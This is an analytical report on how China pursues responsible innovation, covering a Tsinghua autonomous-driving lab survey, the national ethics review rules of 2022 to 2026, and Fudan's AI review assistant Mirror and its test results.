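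### Inside a Tsinghua laboratory

Wang Guoyu's proposals depend on researchers being willing to consider ethics while their work is unfinished. Xu Chang and Wang Nan (2021), in *负责任创新何以可能？* (How is responsible innovation possible?), studied this in a self-driving car laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where they spent nearly five months, interviewed researchers and collected questionnaires from all 42 members. The laboratory did not build general-purpose models, but the study is a rare look at RRI among Chinese engineers.

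Only three of the 42 had heard of responsible innovation, and all three were staff researchers. After reading a description, 39 agreed with it. Their agreement is weak evidence of support, because the description promised harmonious development of technology and society, which few people would reject. The three who disagreed wanted to do purely technical work or feared that consulting so many people would slow them down.

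Answers to more specific questions varied with the kind of work people did:

| Group | Members | Think researchers should consider social and ethical issues | Do not consider them in their current work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (what the car detects) | 15 | 6 | 13 |
| Decision (what the car should do) | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Control (carrying out the decision) | 13 | 8 | 10 |

Those who did not consider these issues said the technology was still too basic. Most members would welcome social scientists and humanities scholars, but the perception and control researchers wanted them to join after the technology had developed further. Ten of the 14 decision researchers wanted them early.

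The perception group's answers are the most worrying for Wang's approach, because a car that does not recognise a pedestrian cannot make an ethical decision about that person. The panda, the apple and the biased labelling of faces were all failures of perception.

The interviews provide some evidence that ethics training helps. All graduate students who entered from 2018 onward had to take a course in research ethics. Those who had taken it said they now thought more about the ethics of their choices, while an earlier student had noticed ethical problems but did not know where to start. Students also paid more attention to ethics when their supervisors did. These are self-reports, so they cannot show whether the course changed any designs.

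Xu and Wang Nan also followed a project on how a car should behave at junctions, and they believe it put all four dimensions into practice. For anticipation, the team realised that pedestrians differ in their behaviour and divided them into cautious and aggressive types. For reflexivity, it discussed and rejected two technical methods before choosing one that imitates human driving. For inclusion, 33 drivers each supplied 32.5 hours of data, and the team accepted their suggested changes to how it collected three kinds of data. For responsiveness, Xu and Wang Nan point to the products that followed, including a traffic system that they credit with a 5 per cent gain in safety.

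This reading is generous. Much of it describes good engineering, and a team can bring a product to market without changing direction in response to objections. The drivers' suggestions are the best evidence, since outsiders did change the research, but they changed only how the team collected data. The pedestrians whom the car would classify had no say.

The study covers one laboratory, and some of its figures are wrong or inconsistent. Xu and Wang Nan give 29 out of 42 as 67.44 per cent, when it is 69 per cent, and they count 22 perception and control researchers in one place and 28 in another. These errors do not affect the large differences between the groups.

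When Xu and Wang Nan asked the 42 respondents what would encourage responsible innovation, 41 chose better incentives, 30 chose binding laws or ethical rules, and 15 chose supervision by society. Xu and Wang Nan conclude that incentives matter most, although on a separate question about obstacles, more people chose researchers' understanding of responsible innovation than chose incentives.

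## Ethics committees and China's review system

Most of the Tsinghua researchers wanted binding laws or ethical rules. From 2022 the Chinese government issued several such rules, which assign most of the work to ethics committees. Wang defends these committees, but she also says good governance takes more than a committee's approval.

### Three levels of governance

Wang (2023) argues in *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology* that ethical governance should include three levels. At the first, authorities govern ethical problems themselves by dealing with breaches at the frontier of research. At the second, they use ethics as a tool of governance, with norms that bind researchers. The third is good governance, in which both the process and the purpose must be responsible, serve human well-being and be morally justifiable.

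The gene-edited babies of 2018 show how the levels differ, though Wang does not use this example. At a summit in Hong Kong, the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of human embryos in an attempt to make the children immune to HIV. The editing was illegal and led to the birth of three girls, as Zhang, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel (2023) recount in *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*.

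Sending him to prison was first-level governance. It punished him and may deter others, but it came after the births.

Second-level governance would have meant trying to stop him beforehand. Under the present rules, an ethics committee must approve even basic research that alters the genes of human embryos, and a second panel of experts must agree. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, see the case as a reason China has moved from reacting to scandals towards anticipating them. A researcher can still evade such rules by hiding a project or forging an approval.

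On the third level, people would ask whether anyone had a good enough reason to edit these embryos, and whether the authorities were protecting the girls or mainly the country's reputation. A government that jailed He Jiankui, tightened the rules and then forgot the children would do well on the first two levels but fail on the third. This level is closest to RRI because it includes the purpose of the work. It is also the hardest to write into a regulation, because someone has to judge whether the regulation itself is justified.

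In *Ethics committees promote responsible research in China*, Wang (2024) describes how research ethics developed in the country and explains why ethics review promotes responsible innovation. The rules suggest one way it could do this, because a committee sees a project before it starts, can demand changes and can halt it later. This would provide some of the responsiveness missing from the proposals Wang and her co-authors made for synthetic biology and general models.

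### From principle to procedure

In March 2022, the Communist Party's leadership and the central government published a policy document, the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in 2025. The Opinions define science and technology ethics (科技伦理) as the values and norms that research and development must follow. Their first requirement is "ethics first" (伦理先行), which means institutions should deal with ethical problems at their source, focus on prevention and apply ethical requirements throughout a project.

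The Opinions set out principles and leave the procedure to later rules. Ten bodies, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology, set out that procedure in the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which took effect in December 2023 and which CSET has also translated. The Measures cover research on people, including surveys and the use of personal data, research on laboratory animals, and other work that could endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An organisation must set up an ethics committee if it works in areas such as medicine, life sciences or AI and its research involves ethically sensitive matters. Others may set one up or use another organisation's committee.

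When a hospital wants to test a brain implant for severe depression, for example, the research team first assesses the ethical risks, then sends an ethics committee its research plan, emergency plan, consent forms, and details of its funding sources and any conflicts of interest. The committee has at least seven members, including scientists, people trained in ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the hospital. At least five must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support the decision. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the trial, approve it with changes, ask for a revised version or reject it.

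This trial would need more than the hospital committee's approval, because invasive brain implants for mental illness are on a list of seven high-risk activities. The provincial or national authority must also convene a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the hospital's committee. If the trial goes ahead, the committee reviews it at least every six months (a year for most other projects) and can suspend or end it. Two members can review a minimal-risk study by themselves, and in an emergency the review should take no more than 72 hours.

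The committee's independence is a weak point. The hospital must guarantee that independence, but it also provides the committee's staff and money. A researcher who disagrees with a decision appeals to the same committee, while a patient group that objects to an approval can only file a complaint about a violation. The expert panel must consider the needs of technological development when it judges whether the committee assessed the risks reasonably.

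### The measures for AI

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft AI ethics rules, whose title CSET translates as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final version has a new title, 人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）, or *Measures for the Ethics Review and Services of AI Science and Technology (Trial)*. Ten government bodies issued it on 20 March 2026 with immediate effect, and the ministry announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

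The measures have no expiry date, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists them as adopted. They are therefore in force in late 2026, though still labelled a trial. In May the ministry started a programme in selected provinces to work out how to apply them, as Xinhua reported in *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

The legal scholar Zhu Yue (2025), in the *Xinmin Evening News* that October, praised the draft for bringing ethics into both how companies are organised and every stage of an AI system's life. Zhu contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which does not set up this kind of ethics review. If Zhu is right, China has imposed a formal duty where Europe mostly relies on other rules.

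The final version improves on the draft in some respects. Committees must now ask first whether a project has scientific and social value, a question that came last in the draft. They then consider fairness, control, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. The draft required a committee only where an organisation had "the necessary prerequisites", which would have given reluctant companies an easy excuse not to set one up. The final text refers to the 2023 Measures instead. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, on the website Geopolitechs, interprets this as requiring a committee in every organisation developing AI, but the 2023 Measures require one only for ethically sensitive work.

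The anticipation of risks became narrower in the final text, however. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of a system's intended use, misuse and abuse, while the final text mentions only the risks of its expected application, along with plans for monitoring and early warning. The change matters most for general models, whose uses and abilities are the hardest to foresee.

According to *China Electronics News*, three kinds of AI project need a second review: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems able to mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety is at stake. A company may skip the second review if other AI rules that cover ethics already require it to register its product or get it approved. Many chatbots could qualify for this exemption. SESEC, a European standards office in China, notes in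 *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* that the measures have no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws.

### What "responsible innovation" requires

All three texts use the phrase. In the Opinions, responsible innovation is the goal of "ethics first", and "responsible research and innovation" is something that training should encourage. Both sets of measures name responsible innovation among their purposes in Article 1. The Chinese wording of the 2023 Measures is 促进负责任创新, "to promote responsible innovation". None of the texts defines it, so its practical meaning depends on the duties that follow:

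| Dimension | What the rules make mandatory | What they leave out or only encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Risk assessment before work starts, with plans for prevention and emergencies | Study of misuse, in the AI measures |
| Reflexivity | Ethics training, and a statement of the project's purpose and value | Researchers' examination of their own assumptions |
| Inclusion | Committee members from several fields and from outside the organisation | Public participation |
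| Responsiveness | Reports of changed risks, follow-up reviews, and a committee's power to demand changes or stop the work | Any duty to respond to public objections |

Anticipation and responsiveness have the firmest legal basis. A committee that can end a project is an advance on the 2022 paper, which called for interdisciplinary committees and third-party review but did not specify such a power. However, the committee responds to risks that it or the researchers have noticed, and nobody has to change anything if most people do not want the product.

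Inclusion remains the weakest element. The outside member of an AI committee could be an engineer from another company. Separate 2023 rules for medical research on people go further by requiring a representative of society from outside the institution. The Opinions encourage "reasonable participation" by the public, but for potentially controversial projects they direct organisations to popularise the science and guide people to see the matter scientifically. This treats disagreement largely as a lack of knowledge, whereas Wang and her co-authors wanted the public to take part in the decisions.

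### Mirror, an AI system for ethics review

To help committees handle the growing number of reviews, Wang's institute and other Fudan teams built an AI system called Mirror, which they presented in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025), it uses a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The university and its Zhongshan Hospital were already piloting it.

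Mirror has four modules. The rule updater collects new laws and policies. The graph builder arranges their requirements in a network by field of research, and the matcher selects those that apply to a project. The reviewer checks the project's documents against each selected requirement and writes a report.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Mirror*, a technical paper with Wang as a corresponding author. They break each rule into a condition, a person responsible, a word such as "must" or "may", and an action. For example, a rule might be that if a study takes blood samples, the investigator must obtain written consent. The system keeps every rule that could apply, because missing a violation is worse than checking a rule needlessly. For each rule, it finds the five most relevant passages in the application, decides whether the project complies and gives its reasons.

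The team tested this on 100 real applications with the identifying details removed, in which experts had marked the violations. They gave rival models the same rules and passages, and also tried those models without help:

| System | Violations it found | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 15% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 with Mirror's rules | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with Mirror's rules | 46% | 85% |
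| Qwen3-8B with Mirror's rules | 55% | 61% |
| Mirror | 94% | 76% |

The team built Mirror's model from Qwen3-8B, so the gap between the last two rows shows how much the special training helped. Mirror would miss about six of every 100 violations. About a quarter of its warnings would be false alarms, which a human reviewer can dismiss fairly easily. The applications were mostly for standard life-science studies, so the scores may not hold for risky clinical trials or AI projects. The rival models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

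Mirror did less well on a separate test of questions about ethics and regulation. It got 76 per cent of the general research-ethics questions right when it answered directly, but 69 per cent when it reasoned first. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, got 83 per cent with reasoning. These figures should be treated with caution, because the company model that wrote the training questions also graded the open-ended answers.

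### Can rule matching reach the third level?

Rule matching is a second-level tool. A committee can use it to check whether a project follows the rules, but not to judge whether the rules are good or the project is worth doing. For example, a delivery company might want to monitor its drivers' emotions. If the consent forms and data protection were in order, Mirror might find no violation, even if the drivers had agreed only because they feared for their jobs.

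Ding and colleagues recognise that some cases need more than rules, so they built a second mode for them. AI agents play the committee members, while another agent plays the lead researcher and answers their objections. The members consider ten topics, including justice, vulnerability and scientific validity, and a "secretary" agent writes up any unresolved issues.

In one invented proposal, researchers planned to trace a hereditary disease through families. Mirror flagged that genetic tests might reveal that a father was not a child's biological parent, and the simulated researcher had no plan for telling the family or supporting them. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 missed this. The warning is useful, and no rule in the application's path would have produced it. But the team used only ten invented proposals, reported two in detail and gave no scores. They also describe the rival systems inconsistently,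 sometimes as single reviewers and sometimes as committees, so it is hard to tell whether the debate between agents made the difference.

One agent plays a "social representative" who speaks for fairness and vulnerable groups. The medical rules require such a person because an outsider may see what professionals overlook. An agent can list likely objections, but it has no stake in the outcome and nobody it represents can correct it. It might help the real representative prepare for a meeting, but if it replaced that person, the committee would be inclusive only in name.

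Whether Mirror moves a committee closer to Wang's third level therefore depends on how reviewers use it. If it saves them hours of checking forms, they can use that time to consider a project's purpose. But they might also trust a clean report and stop looking, and then the six violations in every 100 that Mirror misses would go through. Ding and colleagues did not test how reviewers behave with the system. Such a test would be more informative than another comparison of models.

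Version 2.0 of the ethics review system Mirror came out in July 2026. It adds medical AI, partly in response to the new AI measures, and is now trained partly on experts' feedback. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as an aid to ethics committees, not a replacement for them.

### Committees in universities and companies

Fudan University notes that China's ethics committees started in medicine and have since expanded to all scientific research. Under the 2023 Measures, a sociologist interviewing migrant workers needs an ethics review, as does a doctor testing a drug. Researchers outside medicine may be less used to applying for review, and committees can't promote responsible innovation in projects that aren't submitted to them.

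In *Framings of innovation, responsibility, and responsible innovation in China*, Li, Owen and Shaw (2023) studied businesses in Changsha County, in the southern province of Hunan. They first asked what innovation and responsibility meant to people there, before introducing the term "responsible innovation", which they describe as almost confined to academics and national policymakers. They conclude that the state's norms, policies and ideology heavily influence how these businesses understand responsibility.

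Companies that take their idea of responsibility from the state may readily set up the ethics committees it demands. Official encouragement had already worked in the county, where the labour union had run a yearly assessment of corporate social responsibility since 2011, with certificates, cash and press coverage for the best companies. Many companies knew the term well. But the "ethics" part of the assessment covered matters such as pricing and charitable giving. A company could score well without asking whether anyone needed its new product, and it could likewise treat an ethics committee as one more official requirement.

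Li and colleagues finished their study before the 2023 Measures appeared, so it cannot show what the committees have done. Organisations must now send the government a yearly report on their committees' work. Figures on how many projects the committees changed or stopped would be much better evidence than the number of committees.

### Small, quick steps

Liang Zheng, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, puts more weight on changing the rules quickly. In July 2026 Liang made the case for "agile governance" to the *People's Daily* journalist Wang Meihua. Liang argues that because AI changes so fast, a complete law may be out of date by the time it is enacted, so regulators should take "small, quick steps" (小步快走). When a problem appears, they first check whether existing rules can deal with it and publish guidance on applying them. Courts can also issue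 interpretations. Formal regulations come later, once people understand the problem and broadly agree on it, as happened with facial recognition.

The two approaches are compatible, and the 2022 Opinions list agile governance alongside "ethics first". Both Liang and Wang want developers to think about people's interests from the start, and Liang rejects building capabilities first and repairing the damage afterwards. But a committee changes a project under fairly stable rules, while agile governance changes the rules themselves. Agile governance is thus a form of responsiveness for regulators, and would suit a technology whose risks nobody can list in advance. Liang also wants industry and the public to take part, but does not explain how an ordinary person would influence the next step.

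Regulating in small steps means that someone has to suffer a problem before regulators notice it, and guidance is easier to ignore than a committee that can stop a project. Liang accepts that this approach is inadequate for the gravest risks, such as losing control of an AI system, and wants red lines there. Liang's model is the editing of human reproductive cells, where the authorities should close off the area first and allow research only when the techniques and the understanding of them are mature.
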